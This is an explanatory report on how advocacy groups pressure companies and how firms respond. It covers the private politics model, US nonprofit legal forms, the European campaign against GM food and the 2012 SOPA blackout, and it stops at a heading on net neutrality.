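# Civil society campaigns on technology and how companies respond to them

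## Advocacy groups, their targets and the answers firms can give

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage. At least a dozen employees resigned over the work. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

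The letter was advocacy, which is an organised effort to change a law, a public decision or a company's conduct. Most advocacy comes from civil society, meaning organised groups that are neither part of the state nor run for profit, such as campaign groups, unions, charities and residents' associations. Employees who act together also count, even at the world's largest companies, because they speak for themselves and not for the firm. Trade associations are harder to classify. US tax law exempts them from income tax much as it does charities, but their members are businesses, so it makes more sense to count them with the firms.

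A grassroots campaign gets its influence from many ordinary participants rather than from a few paid lobbyists. The distinction is blurry, since many groups employ a lobbyist whom legislators agree to meet only because thousands of voters support her.

### Through the state or through the firm

A group that wants companies to behave differently can go to the state. It can back a bill, answer a regulator's consultation, sue, or (if its legal form allows) help elect sympathetic candidates. A new law binds every firm in the jurisdiction, including those that would never have agreed to it.

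A group can also put pressure on the company directly. In *Private Politics*, the economist David Baron (2003) gave this approach its name, using the term for conflicts that the parties fight out and settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts. The pressure can come from boycotting customers, protesters or, as at Google, the firm's own staff.

Advocacy groups usually target firms because the state looks slow or blocked. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, give the example of the Sierra Club, a US environmental group, which failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards and then announced that it would go to the customers. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, complained in the same period that lobbying governments took forever and that corporations could easily counter-lobby.

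But private politics only works on a firm with something to lose. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wanted to stop logging in old-growth forests, but shoppers wouldn't recognise the timber companies' brands, so RAN started with the companies' customers. It persuaded Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, then the home improvement retailer Home Depot, then its competitor Lowe's, which agreed before RAN had run any advertisements. Boise Cascade, a timber company facing the loss of part of its market, agreed to stop logging old growth. Targeting one company at a time also makes it easier for supporters to take part. Motorists can avoid one brand of petrol more easily than they can avoid petrol altogether, and the other brands may change their practices early to avoid being targeted next.

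Baron and Diermeier put the encounter into a small model. The group makes a demand, promises a reward if the firm agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. The firm gives way only if

$$\pi(x_D) + r \ge \pi(x_0) - h$$

where $x_0$ is its present practice, $x_D$ the practice the group demands, $\pi$ the profit under each, $r$ the reward (public praise, a seal of approval, a promise to leave the firm alone) and $h$ the harm. A group that knows these quantities will raise its demand until the two sides are equal. The firm then ends up worse off than before the campaign began, which is why Baron and Diermeier liken the arrangement to extortion.

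Some firms will refuse on principle whatever a group offers or threatens, and the group knows only the probability $p$ that its target can be persuaded. In the worked example, where the cost of delivering rewards or harm rises with the square of the amount, the harm that the group threatens is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Other things equal, a firm with an 80 per cent chance of being persuadable therefore faces four times the threat that a firm at 50 per cent faces. The group can threaten more harm when it is less likely to have to carry out the threat. This implies that a company's reputation for giving way invites harsher campaigns.

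The model simplifies real cases in at least one important way, because the firm can only accept or reject the demand. Google's staff, for example, asked the company to cancel a contract, and it instead let the contract run its full eighteen months and did not renew it.

Companies can withdraw the concessions they make to campaigners. After Maven, Google published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company removed this pledge from its public website in February 2025. Changes won through the state are formally more durable, but somebody has to enforce them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, includes a case in which plaintiffs challenged the formula Idaho used to set budgets under Medicaid,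 the public health insurance programme. They won a court-mandated replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully implemented it by 2026.

Groups therefore often use both routes, sometimes turning to one when the other closes and sometimes combining them because pressure on one adds to pressure on the other. A protest against a firm can attract politicians, and the prospect of regulation puts further pressure on the firm. Legal action can also add to the pressure on a firm. Public interest groups coordinated several lawsuits against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over harm to teenagers. The company restricted minors' access to its chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the suits had ended.

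### Five responses

A firm can answer a campaign in five ways, running from the most helpful to the least:

- It can support the campaign by funding it, joining it or endorsing its demand. After Citigroup had given way to RAN over the financing of environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call the two banks next on RAN's list and urge them to make similar changes.
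- It can concede, changing its conduct in the direction the campaigners want. Baron (2003), writing for general readers, describes how Greenpeace targeted Coca-Cola directly over HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and how the company announced that it would eliminate them from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.
- It can stay silent, neither answering the demand nor changing course. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter in 2026 against a new Pentagon deal, and a researcher at the company told Nolan that the nearest thing to a reply was an internal memo that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.
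- It can oppose the campaign by lobbying, advertising or spending on elections. Shell and BP Amoco belonged to an oil industry lobby that, in Gilding's account, dismissed climate change, until both companies left it.
- It can obstruct, which means limiting the campaigners' ability to act or to learn the facts, for example by subpoena, secrecy agreement or dismissal. In Peculiar, Missouri, a developer required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from sharing details of a planned data centre with residents, as Pi and colleagues recount.

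This report uses the scale to compare the cases that follow, but it is not established in the research literature. Pi and colleagues identified a different set of six tactics in their 43 disputes: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting how people can bring a challenge, defending the AI system as the right choice, keeping information secret, and making small or slow concessions. Most of these fit the five responses fairly well. Denial and defence are forms of opposition, while restricting challenges and keeping information secret are often obstruction. Their list does not include support, which is unsurprising because every case in their sample began with a demand on an institution. Some activists work differently. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a firm with a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise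 to identify the benefits of changing its practices.

Small, slow concessions are hard to classify. A company that compensates the one customer who complained but leaves the system running for everyone else has conceded something, but it may also have delayed wider changes by several years. Silence can be hard to classify too. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military, which did not answer the letter but was hardly neutral.

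A firm can also take different positions on different questions at the same time. While Greene's division was letting Maven lapse, it was pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. According to a former employee who had resigned over Maven, Google later closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network to make it harder for staff to organise. If she is right about the purpose, the company conceded on Maven but then obstructed the next campaign. Google did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

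Companies' positions also change over time. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it supported the limits its competitor Anthropic wanted on military uses of AI. It then signed a Pentagon contract that permitted "all lawful use". After staff dissent and a customer boycott, it promised to renegotiate parts of the deal. Any single label for OpenAI's position would therefore be wrong for most of the dispute.

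### Astroturfing, legal forms and donors

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is paid activity made to look like spontaneous public support. The deception lies in hiding who pays, not in the payment itself, since nearly every lasting advocacy group has salaried staff and donors. A company that openly funds a group sharing its view of a bill is engaging in ordinary support or opposition, but it becomes astroturfing if the group presents itself as a spontaneous gathering of worried parents.

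Whether an outsider can tell the difference depends a good deal on whether a group must name its donors. In the United States, that depends on the group's legal form. Three forms matter most for the American cases, and the first two are named after paragraphs of the federal tax code.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity in the everyday sense. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the law restricts the charity's political activity. The charity may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities. The statute does not define that phrase. Courts have considered how much time a charity spends on lobbying, how important lobbying is to its purpose and how continuously it lobbies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2015,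 updated August 2026). Most charities can choose a numerical spending limit instead, though few do. Private foundations, which typically draw their money from a few donors and make grants to other groups, pay a tax on any lobbying expenditure.

Groups that want to change laws usually form a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. Gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible, but the IRS (the federal tax authority) confirms that lobbying may be its primary activity. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. Many campaigners set up both a charity, which can attract deductible gifts and do research, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbies. The two must be legally separate and keep their money apart.

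Super PACs exist to spend money on elections. They arose from two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may give them unlimited sums, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all. Super PACs can pay for advertisements telling people how to vote, but they cannot give money to candidates or coordinate the advertisements with them.

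| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | No substantial part of its activities | No support for or opposition to candidates | Large donors go to the IRS, not to the public; private foundations must publish theirs |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No limit, if related to its purpose | Permitted if not the primary activity | Generally neither to the IRS nor to the public; some go to the FEC if the group buys election advertising |
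| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending, no gifts to candidates | To the FEC, and public |

The rules for the first two forms come from the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* and from later regulations. Under those regulations, the IRS explains, only charities and political organisations must generally report their donors' names to it. A 501(c)(4) must still keep its substantial donors' names in its own records.

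A company that gives to a super PAC appears in the public record, but one that gives to a 501(c)(4), which then gives to a super PAC, may not, because the super PAC reports only the group that handed over the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* likewise notes that super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the funds is not necessarily disclosed. This gap protects both corporate money and small donors who fear being identified, and the courts have taken the donors' fears seriously. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities reveal their large donors to the state. As of August 2026 a federal appeals court was considering whether even requiring charities to report donors to the IRS is constitutional.

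### The choice of cases

The eight campaigns in the following sections differ in who campaigned, whom they targeted and what the firms did. The campaigners include European opponents of genetically modified food, Google's own engineers, people who live next to planned data centres and groups that want developers to stop training more capable AI models. Some pressed a single company, while others pressed an industry or a legislature. The cases cover all five responses, including the rarer one in which firms joined a campaign.

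Most of the cases are American and all are well known, so the selection is biased. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample also leans towards high-profile disputes, because they drew it from press reports, an incident database and earlier studies. Similarly, *Private Politics Daily* (2016) observes that the existing literature on private politics has concentrated on large campaigns such as consumer boycotts.

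Small, quick campaigns are the most likely to go unrecorded. If Lowe's had been a local chain and RAN a local group, probably nobody would have written down that the company gave in before the first advertisement. Nobody keeps a list of the letters that companies ignored until the senders gave up, either, so silence must be a more common response than the famous cases suggest. Leaving out the quiet wins makes campaigning look harder than it is, and leaving out the ignored letters has the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the proportion of wins among these eight campaigns is very weak evidence of how often campaigns win.

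## The European campaign against genetically modified food

Seed companies designed the first genetically modified (GM) crops for farmers. Monsanto, an American chemicals and seed company, sold soya with an added gene that let it survive glyphosate, a weedkiller Monsanto also made, so growers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant maize carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that made it produce its own insecticide. Both crops could cut a farmer's costs, but for shoppers the food tasted the same and was hardly any cheaper. American grain handlers mixed the modified soya with the rest of the crop, and EU law did not yet require a label, so when the first shipments reached Europe in 1996, food makers couldn't tell which of their soya ingredients came from modified plants.

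In March 1996 the British government, after long insisting that beef was safe, announced that BSE ("mad cow disease") had probably spread to people. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but the announcement made official assurances about food much less credible. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) quotes a north London woman on GM food in 1996: "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry."

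That same summer the British company Zeneca sold tomato paste in cans labelled "genetically altered", and it outsold every competitor, so BSE had not made rejection of GM food inevitable. Shoppers could see that the paste was genetically modified and choose another can, but they could not do this with the soya. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, but only from 22 to 25 per cent in the Netherlands.

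### Framing and crop destruction

Critics of genetic engineering had been building their case since the 1980s, mostly at international conferences that the public never heard about. By the late 1990s the coalition included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer associations, religious groups and farmers' unions. They objected to the process of genetic engineering, whatever the product. A cotton plant that resists weevils and a tomato that ripens slowly have little in common technically, but the campaign labelled both "GMOs" (genetically modified organisms). EU law had made the same distinction since 1990 by requiring extra checks on every such product, whereas US regulators generally judged the finished product.

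Drug makers used similar techniques to produce insulin, and few people objected. *Opposition to transgenic technologies*, an article on how activists framed the issue, notes that no posters warned of "Frankenpills". Diabetics could see what the technology was for, unlike shoppers buying biscuits made with modified ingredients.

The arguments widened as the campaign went on. In France the Confédération Paysanne, a union of small farmers, began with the risks of GM crops and moved on to globalisation and the power of multinationals. According to *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, an Open University paper, the European Commission had made this easier by presenting GM crops as something global competition obliged Europe to adopt, which gave critics of free trade a reason to oppose them.

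Some activists also tore up trial crops. Most attacks on British test sites were secret, because the activists wanted to make trials expensive more than they wanted to get on television. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The attacks can't explain all of that fall, because by then companies also had little prospect of selling the crops they tested.

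The public protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others undressed at the World Food Summit, but no rally in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and used the press to push supermarkets to remove GM food from their shelves. The British supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé UK followed in the spring of 1999, and so did nearly every other large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe.

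*Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), by the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, is the best-known account of why the campaign worked. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers, who sell to food processors, who sell to retailers. Each depends on the next buyer, so pressure on a buyer also affects the suppliers before it. After two decades of mergers, a few large supermarket chains controlled much of Europe's grocery trade and could dictate recipes to their suppliers. They also competed fiercely, often on perceived quality, and feared losing customers to rivals. Farmers outside the EU stopped planting GM varieties because European buyers might refuse the harvest, and seed companies then cut back development.

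Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, calls such features "industry structures" and sees them as a main reason for the movement's success. The term in her title, "industry opportunity structures", adapts an older idea from the study of social movements, that protesters succeed when there are openings in the political system. She argues that an industry can have such openings too. They may be economic (who depends on whom for sales), organisational (how concentrated each stage of the trade is) or cultural (for instance, what buyers and managers think good food is).

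Baron and Diermeier's inequality leads to much the same conclusion. European food makers already had suppliers of ordinary soya, so a retailer lost little profit by switching compared with the harm it feared from a campaign. The first chain to switch could also advertise that it had done so. Monsanto couldn't switch, because the modified seed was its product. World sales of GM seed had grown from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and no reward Greenpeace could offer would have made up for losing that market. On the five-point scale, the retailers conceded, while Monsanto opposed, spending $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

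Monsanto aimed its advertising at the public, but neglecting the food companies may have been its bigger mistake. Mohorčich reports that agricultural technology firms did little to reassure European processors and retailers, who came to see the firms as arrogant and a liability.

A producer's own managers may also disagree about a technology, which gives campaigners another way to influence the company. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of the earlier fight over biotechnology in the German drug industry, found that protest weakened the technology's supporters inside the firms and divided senior managers. Some firms then moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

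Several governments banned EU-approved GM crops in 1997, before the supermarket chain Iceland acted, so retailers strengthened a political shift that had already begun. Their decisions still had a separate effect, because bans on planting did not keep imported GM ingredients out of ready meals.

### The moratorium and the rules that replaced it

The political campaign exploited the EU's approval procedure, in which every member state could raise objections to a new crop or ask for more data. Activists identified the governments most likely to do so (Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg) and pointed their regulators to scientific papers and sympathetic scientists. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy, so it was easy to critique them". By 1998 requests for further information had halted approvals.

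France and Britain, which had both favoured the technology, then retreated under pressure at home. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had stricter rules. They had enough votes to block approvals, and the Commission didn't force any through. People call the moratorium *de facto* because no law imposed it. It lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import.

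Since April 2004, EU rules have required food makers to label any food in which more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient comes from an authorised GM crop, even if refining has removed all trace of modified DNA, as it does in soya oil. Each business in the supply chain must also tell the next one if a product contains or was made from GM crops. By then the seed companies had accepted common European rules, because differing national rules were worse for them.

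The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that six countries' own bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe. The ruling changed little for European farmers, who by the late 2010s could legally grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize. Spain planted roughly 100,000 hectares of it. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya as animal feed, and meat and milk from those animals need no GM label.

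The campaigners also failed to keep some of their gains. In 1995 they persuaded the European Parliament to reject a directive on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, but two years later the Parliament passed a modified version.

### The weaker campaign in the United States

American campaigners used similar arguments with much less success. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, conclude that the British movement effectively closed the country's market to GM food, while the American movement had a "negligible impact". By 2006 almost 90 per cent of the US soya crop was genetically modified.

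The Institute for Social Ecology's *Resisting the Engineering of Life* (2001), written from the activists' side, complained that companies told Europeans and Asians that US consumers willingly accepted GM food, when surveys found widespread scepticism. But American retailers were less concentrated than the grain handlers and processors that supplied them, so a worried supermarket had less power over its ingredients. Other scholars put more weight on culture, arguing that Europeans were more receptive to moral objections to tampering with food.

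A comparison of crops within the United States supports the explanation based on industry structure. Campaigners succeeded against the GM potato, which farmers dropped after restaurant and catering chains said they feared campaigns about their French fries. Gerber, a baby food maker, and Heinz also gave up GM ingredients in 1999. These companies had well-known brands, sold food people recognised, and could easily buy a substitute. Maize syrup and soya oil, which go unnoticed in thousands of processed foods, still came from GM crops. American culture was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The GM potato's failure also suggests that "negligible" is a little too strong.

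### Safety and golden rice

When the supermarkets dropped GM food, nobody had shown that eating it harmed people, and the scientific consensus since then is that the approved crops are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. Mohorčich notes that there was little reason to think changing a plant's genes in a laboratory was more dangerous than changing them through conventional breeding. On this view, the campaign persuaded Europe to give up a useful technology because of risks that campaigners hadn't demonstrated.

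Golden rice is the usual example of the campaign's harm. In 2000 a Swiss and German team announced that it had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and many of them die. No country approved the rice for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021. By then, more than a hundred Nobel laureates had signed a letter calling on Greenpeace to end its opposition. Europe's opposition may also have slowed the adoption of other modified crops, because poor countries that depended on farm exports feared losing European customers if they planted them.

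Greenpeace replied that it could not have blocked a product that wasn't ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders then spent years trying to get good yields from an improved one. Vitamin capsules, fortified food and more varied diets were available in the meantime. This reply is fair for the first decade or so, but much less convincing for later events. Protesters destroyed a Philippine field trial in 2013, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked the planting permit in a case that Greenpeace and farmers' groups had brought. It is very hard to estimate how many children the delay harmed, since nobody knows how many families would have eaten the rice.

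The campaigners' second answer was that safety had never been their only test. They asked who would own the seed, whether shoppers could refuse the food and who stood to gain. Those are reasonable questions about a product that offered consumers almost no benefit. But they justify a label much more easily than a ban, and they don't excuse claims that GM food was poisonous.

### The law on new genomic techniques

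Breeders have since adopted gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at chosen places, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GMO rules. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, and the Parliament adopted the law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The European Commission confirms that the law will apply from 17 July 2028.

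The law divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from the GMO rules on risk assessment and authorisation, and food made from them needs no label, but bags of their seed do. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. Most of the old rules still apply to them, including those that let countries ban cultivation. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that a plant can't enter category 1 if the edit makes it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that started the campaign in 1996. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

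This time opponents failed to rouse the public. In *Nouveaux OGM*, an article for a French consumer association, Casalegno observes that the debate stayed within narrow circles, unlike the campaigns led by crop-destroying activists and the farmer José Bové in the 1990s and 2000s. She wonders whether citizens were tired, uninterested or put off by the complexity. *Review 606*, from the campaign site GMWatch, instead links the industry's recovery to Brexit and the rise of the far right.

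The food industry's support probably mattered too. FoodDrinkEurope, which represents food manufacturers, joined some 30 organisations in backing the law, alongside the seed companies' association. In 1999 manufacturers had been the part of the supply chain most vulnerable to campaigners' pressure. Without labels on the finished food, campaigners will also find it harder to turn shoppers against a particular brand, although retailers could still demand guarantees from suppliers.

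The opponents have therefore gone to court. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* reports that eight companies that sell GM-free products and four farming associations asked the EU's General Court in September 2026 to annul the law. Slovakia's government has brought its own case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Campaigners have already won once in England, which had loosened its own rules. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* reports that the High Court ruled in June 2026 that ministers had acted unlawfully, because officials had misadvised the farming minister about the available powers. The High Court will consider in November what should happen to the regulations, according to *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026).

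### GM protests as a precedent for AI

In 2023, soon after the first protests for a pause in AI development, a researcher who had joined several AI protests studied the GM case to see whether such protests could bring about a pause led by the United States. The researcher concluded that they might, but probably not soon, because AI protesters lacked the allies in government that GM campaigners had found in France and elsewhere. The European case also gave some grounds for hope, since a worried public and a few small, well-reported protests had been enough there. The researcher advised AI campaigners to name the companies responsible instead of talking about abstract probabilities, and to work with artists whose jobs were at risk. Boycotts looked less promising because AI developers were already running at a loss and gave many of their products away.

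George Gaskell, whose work Mohorčich cites, found that opposition to biotechnology rose with the amount of press coverage, whether or not the coverage was negative. The researcher also concluded that the hostile tone of the coverage had probably mattered more than its quantity, but Gaskell's finding makes this doubtful.

Europe's moratorium is a weaker analogy for an American pause on AI than it looks, because Europe was mainly a customer for GM crops. Companies developed and planted them on the largest scale in the United States, where the campaign achieved little. The area planted with GM crops worldwide roughly doubled during the moratorium, from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. European campaigners could still count the moratorium as a success, because they wanted the crops out of their own fields and shops. A group that fears what an advanced AI system might do anywhere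 in the world would gain much less from one region's refusal to buy it.

The law also gave GM campaigners an advantage that campaigners for a pause in AI development lack. A GM crop needed approval, so five governments could stop it by withholding their votes. American developers need no comparable permit to train a model, so a campaign for a pause has to get a new rule passed. In that respect, the GM case is a better guide to disputes over data centres, which usually need permission to be built, than to campaigns for a pause.

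## Internet companies in the fights over SOPA and net neutrality

In several American fights over internet law, companies joined the campaigners because they wanted the same result, unlike the European supermarkets, which dropped GM food because they feared becoming a target. The best known was over two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate.

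### What SOPA and PIPA would have required

Since 1998, US law has expected sites that host users' material to remove a pirated song or film once the copyright owner complains, but not to search for pirated copies themselves. This does little against foreign sites that ignore complaints, and American courts can't easily shut those sites down. SOPA and PIPA would have made American companies cut them off. Once the Justice Department had a court order against a foreign site, internet providers would have had to block it, search engines to remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Copyright owners could also have gone to court themselves to cut off a site's payments and advertising.

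Engineers worried most about the blocking. A browser finds a website by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which works as the internet's address book, and providers would have had to withhold some of the addresses. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013), the fullest study of the debate, quotes 87 internet engineers who warned the Senate in 2010 that an earlier version of the bill risked fragmenting the DNS. Sites that depend on what their users post, such as Reddit and Tumblr, feared that a law targeting whole sites instead of single files might make them liable for anything a user uploaded.

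The film and music industries backed the bills through their trade associations, the MPAA and the RIAA. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Screen Actors Guild and legislators from both parties also supported them. The Chamber put the cost of piracy to the American economy at $58 billion a year. Much of the press had published that figure by the time Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, debunked it in January 2012. The supporters did have a real problem, though, because existing law gave them hardly any way to act against foreign sites that made money from pirated films.

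### How the protest came together

Very few people paid attention to the bill for more than a year after Senator Leahy introduced its first version in September 2010. Its opponents were mainly technology news sites and digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge. Demand Progress, a new left-leaning group, ran a petition that eventually collected more than 300,000 signatures. Its founders worked with Patrick Ruffini, a Republican consultant who had set up a group called Don't Censor the Net. Senator Ron Wyden placed a hold on the first bill in November 2010 and on its successor, PIPA, the following May. Without those delays, the legislation would probably have passed before the public noticed it.

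Fight for the Future, which Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded in 2011, came up with the idea of a blackout. On 9 November 2011 the two called in to a meeting at the headquarters of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and proposed that websites block their own pages for a day and direct visitors to Congress. Wilson described the meeting in an interview quoted by Chris Ruen, whose book *Freeloading* attacks online piracy. The Washington groups at the meeting thought the bill was sure to pass, and the people from Silicon Valley said they hadn't even been aware of it. Someone from Mozilla suggested that sites unwilling to block a page could black out their logos instead.

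A first attempt, American Censorship Day, took place a week later. Fight for the Future gave out code for any site to paste into its pages, and Tumblr built a tool that connected its users by phone to their representatives. In December the House Judiciary Committee published a long list of companies that supported SOPA, hoping to show that the bill was good for business, but the campaigners used it as a list of targets. On 22 December a Reddit user announced that he was moving 51 domain names away from Go Daddy, a company on the list that sells and manages them, and others followed. Go Daddy withdrew its support the next day.

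Baron and Diermeier's model of threats and concessions fits this episode well. Moving a domain name is cheap, every customer could see a competitor offering the same service, and Go Daddy had little at stake in the bill. The boycott did only modest harm. On 29 December, the day boycotters had chosen to leave en masse, the company gained more domain names than it lost. It seems to have conceded because of the harm it expected. Video game players put similar pressure on games companies that winter, with some success.

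Reddit announced on 10 January 2012 that it would shut for the day on the 18th. Wikipedia's editors then voted on whether to join in, and about 90 per cent of some 2,100 participants were in favour. A few objected that an encyclopaedia which promises neutrality shouldn't campaign.

### 18 January 2012

*SOPA Blackout Was Biggest Online Protest In History, Backers Say* (New, 2012) reports that the organisers of the blackout counted more than 115,000 participating websites. They also claimed 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, all preliminary figures. Wikipedia, Reddit and Craigslist closed for the day. Others stayed open, including Google, which put a black bar over its logo and linked to a petition that EFF says more than 7 million people signed.

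The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced that 162 million people had seen the blackout page. This figure, the most famous from the protest, is a little misleading because Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost (2012), counts 162 million visits, and one person may well have made several. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) reports that more than 8 million Americans used the page to look up their members of Congress, which is a better measure of political interest. If the organisers' count of calls is roughly right, only a small fraction of those people called.

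Congress reacted within hours. The news organisation ProPublica had been tracking every member's position, and its *SOPA Opera Update* gives the tally before and after the protest.

| Position on SOPA or PIPA | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | no such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

The supporters lost only 15 members, including at least six co-sponsors who withdrew, although people often describe this as a mass change of sides. Most of the new opponents had taken no public position before. They had probably not thought much about the bills, and the protests on 18 January made it politically dangerous to be associated with them. In the Senate, supporters still outnumbered opponents by 37 to 22 on the evening of the 19th, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122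 members*, but Fight for the Future counted at least 36 senators against the bill. The counts differ partly because people classified doubters differently. ProPublica listed Senator Ben Cardin as a supporter because he was still a co-sponsor, even though he had said he wouldn't vote for PIPA as written.

The leaders of both chambers shelved the bills on 20 January, and neither ever reached a vote. The bills had been in trouble before the blackout. Leahy had offered to delay the DNS blocking until someone had studied its effects, SOPA's sponsors were reportedly dropping it from their bill, and on 14 January the White House said it didn't support the bills as written. Ruen, who thought SOPA flawed but fixable, argues that the threat of a blackout had already forced the necessary changes. On this view, the blackout killed a bill that Congress might otherwise have passed in a milder form, and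 most of the campaigners wanted it killed.

### Grassroots or Google

People have disputed the credit ever since. Goodman's *The SOPA Blackout Protest Makes History* quotes Chris Dodd, a former senator who ran the MPAA, accusing internet platforms of skewing the facts to "incite their users in order to further their corporate interests". Ruen goes further and calls the protest a propaganda campaign made to look like a popular uprising. He points to the Mozilla meeting, which Google and Reddit also joined, and to a $300,000 grant from the Media Democracy Fund to Fight for the Future. The fund was finalising another $759,000 after the victory. As a 501(c)(4), Fight for the Future didn't have to name its other funders publicly.

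The technology news site Techdirt took the opposite view. *People Realizing That It Wasn't Google Lobbying That Stopped PIPA/SOPA* describes large technology companies as latecomers to a loose coalition in which ideas came from many directions. Techdirt had campaigned against the bills, so neither it nor Ruen is a neutral source.

Benkler and colleagues tried to settle the matter by mapping the online debate. They started with stories that mentioned the bills by name, then used a program to follow the links in those stories to others on the subject, repeating this until it found no new ones. This produced 9,757 stories from September 2010 to the end of January 2012. For each week, they measured a source's importance by how often other sites linked to it. They also read much of the material and talked to people involved.

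Techdirt received the most links, 337, followed by EFF with 315 and then Reddit and Wikipedia. Google ranked 22nd with 64, most of them to its petition page. The researchers describe three stages. First, a small group of specialist journalists, nonprofits and experts kept the argument going for more than a year. Larger sites and companies joined from mid-November 2011, and millions of ordinary users took part in the final week. By then the early opponents had shifted the debate from piracy to censorship.

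This is good evidence about who shaped the public argument, but much weaker evidence against the claim that Google's lobbyists won the fight, because a private meeting with a senator leaves no links. Benkler and colleagues concede this, and they also left out Facebook, Twitter and email. The best argument against the lobbying theory is the timing. Technology companies had lobbied against SOPA and signed joint letters in the autumn, but the bills kept moving. Then about 70 members of Congress came out against them in one day.

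On the evidence, nonprofits had the idea for the protest and companies supplied much of the audience. Google's petition accounted for most of the signatures, if the organisers' total of 10 million included it. But Wikipedia, the site that made the protest famous, belonged to a charity and joined after an open vote of its volunteers, so it counts as civil society in this report. Ruen's accusation of false grassroots is also weak, because he doesn't show that a technology company secretly paid for the protest. He does show that a small group planned it, but that is true of most protests, and Wilson openly acknowledged the group's role a week afterwards.

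His complaint about honesty is stronger. Wilson's most successful Reddit post claimed that the MPAA would soon be able to block Americans' access to any website. But the bill required a court order and evidence that the site was devoted to infringement. Critics had sound reasons to think those requirements were too loose, but a reader of the post wouldn't have known the requirements existed.

### Net neutrality from 2014 to 2025

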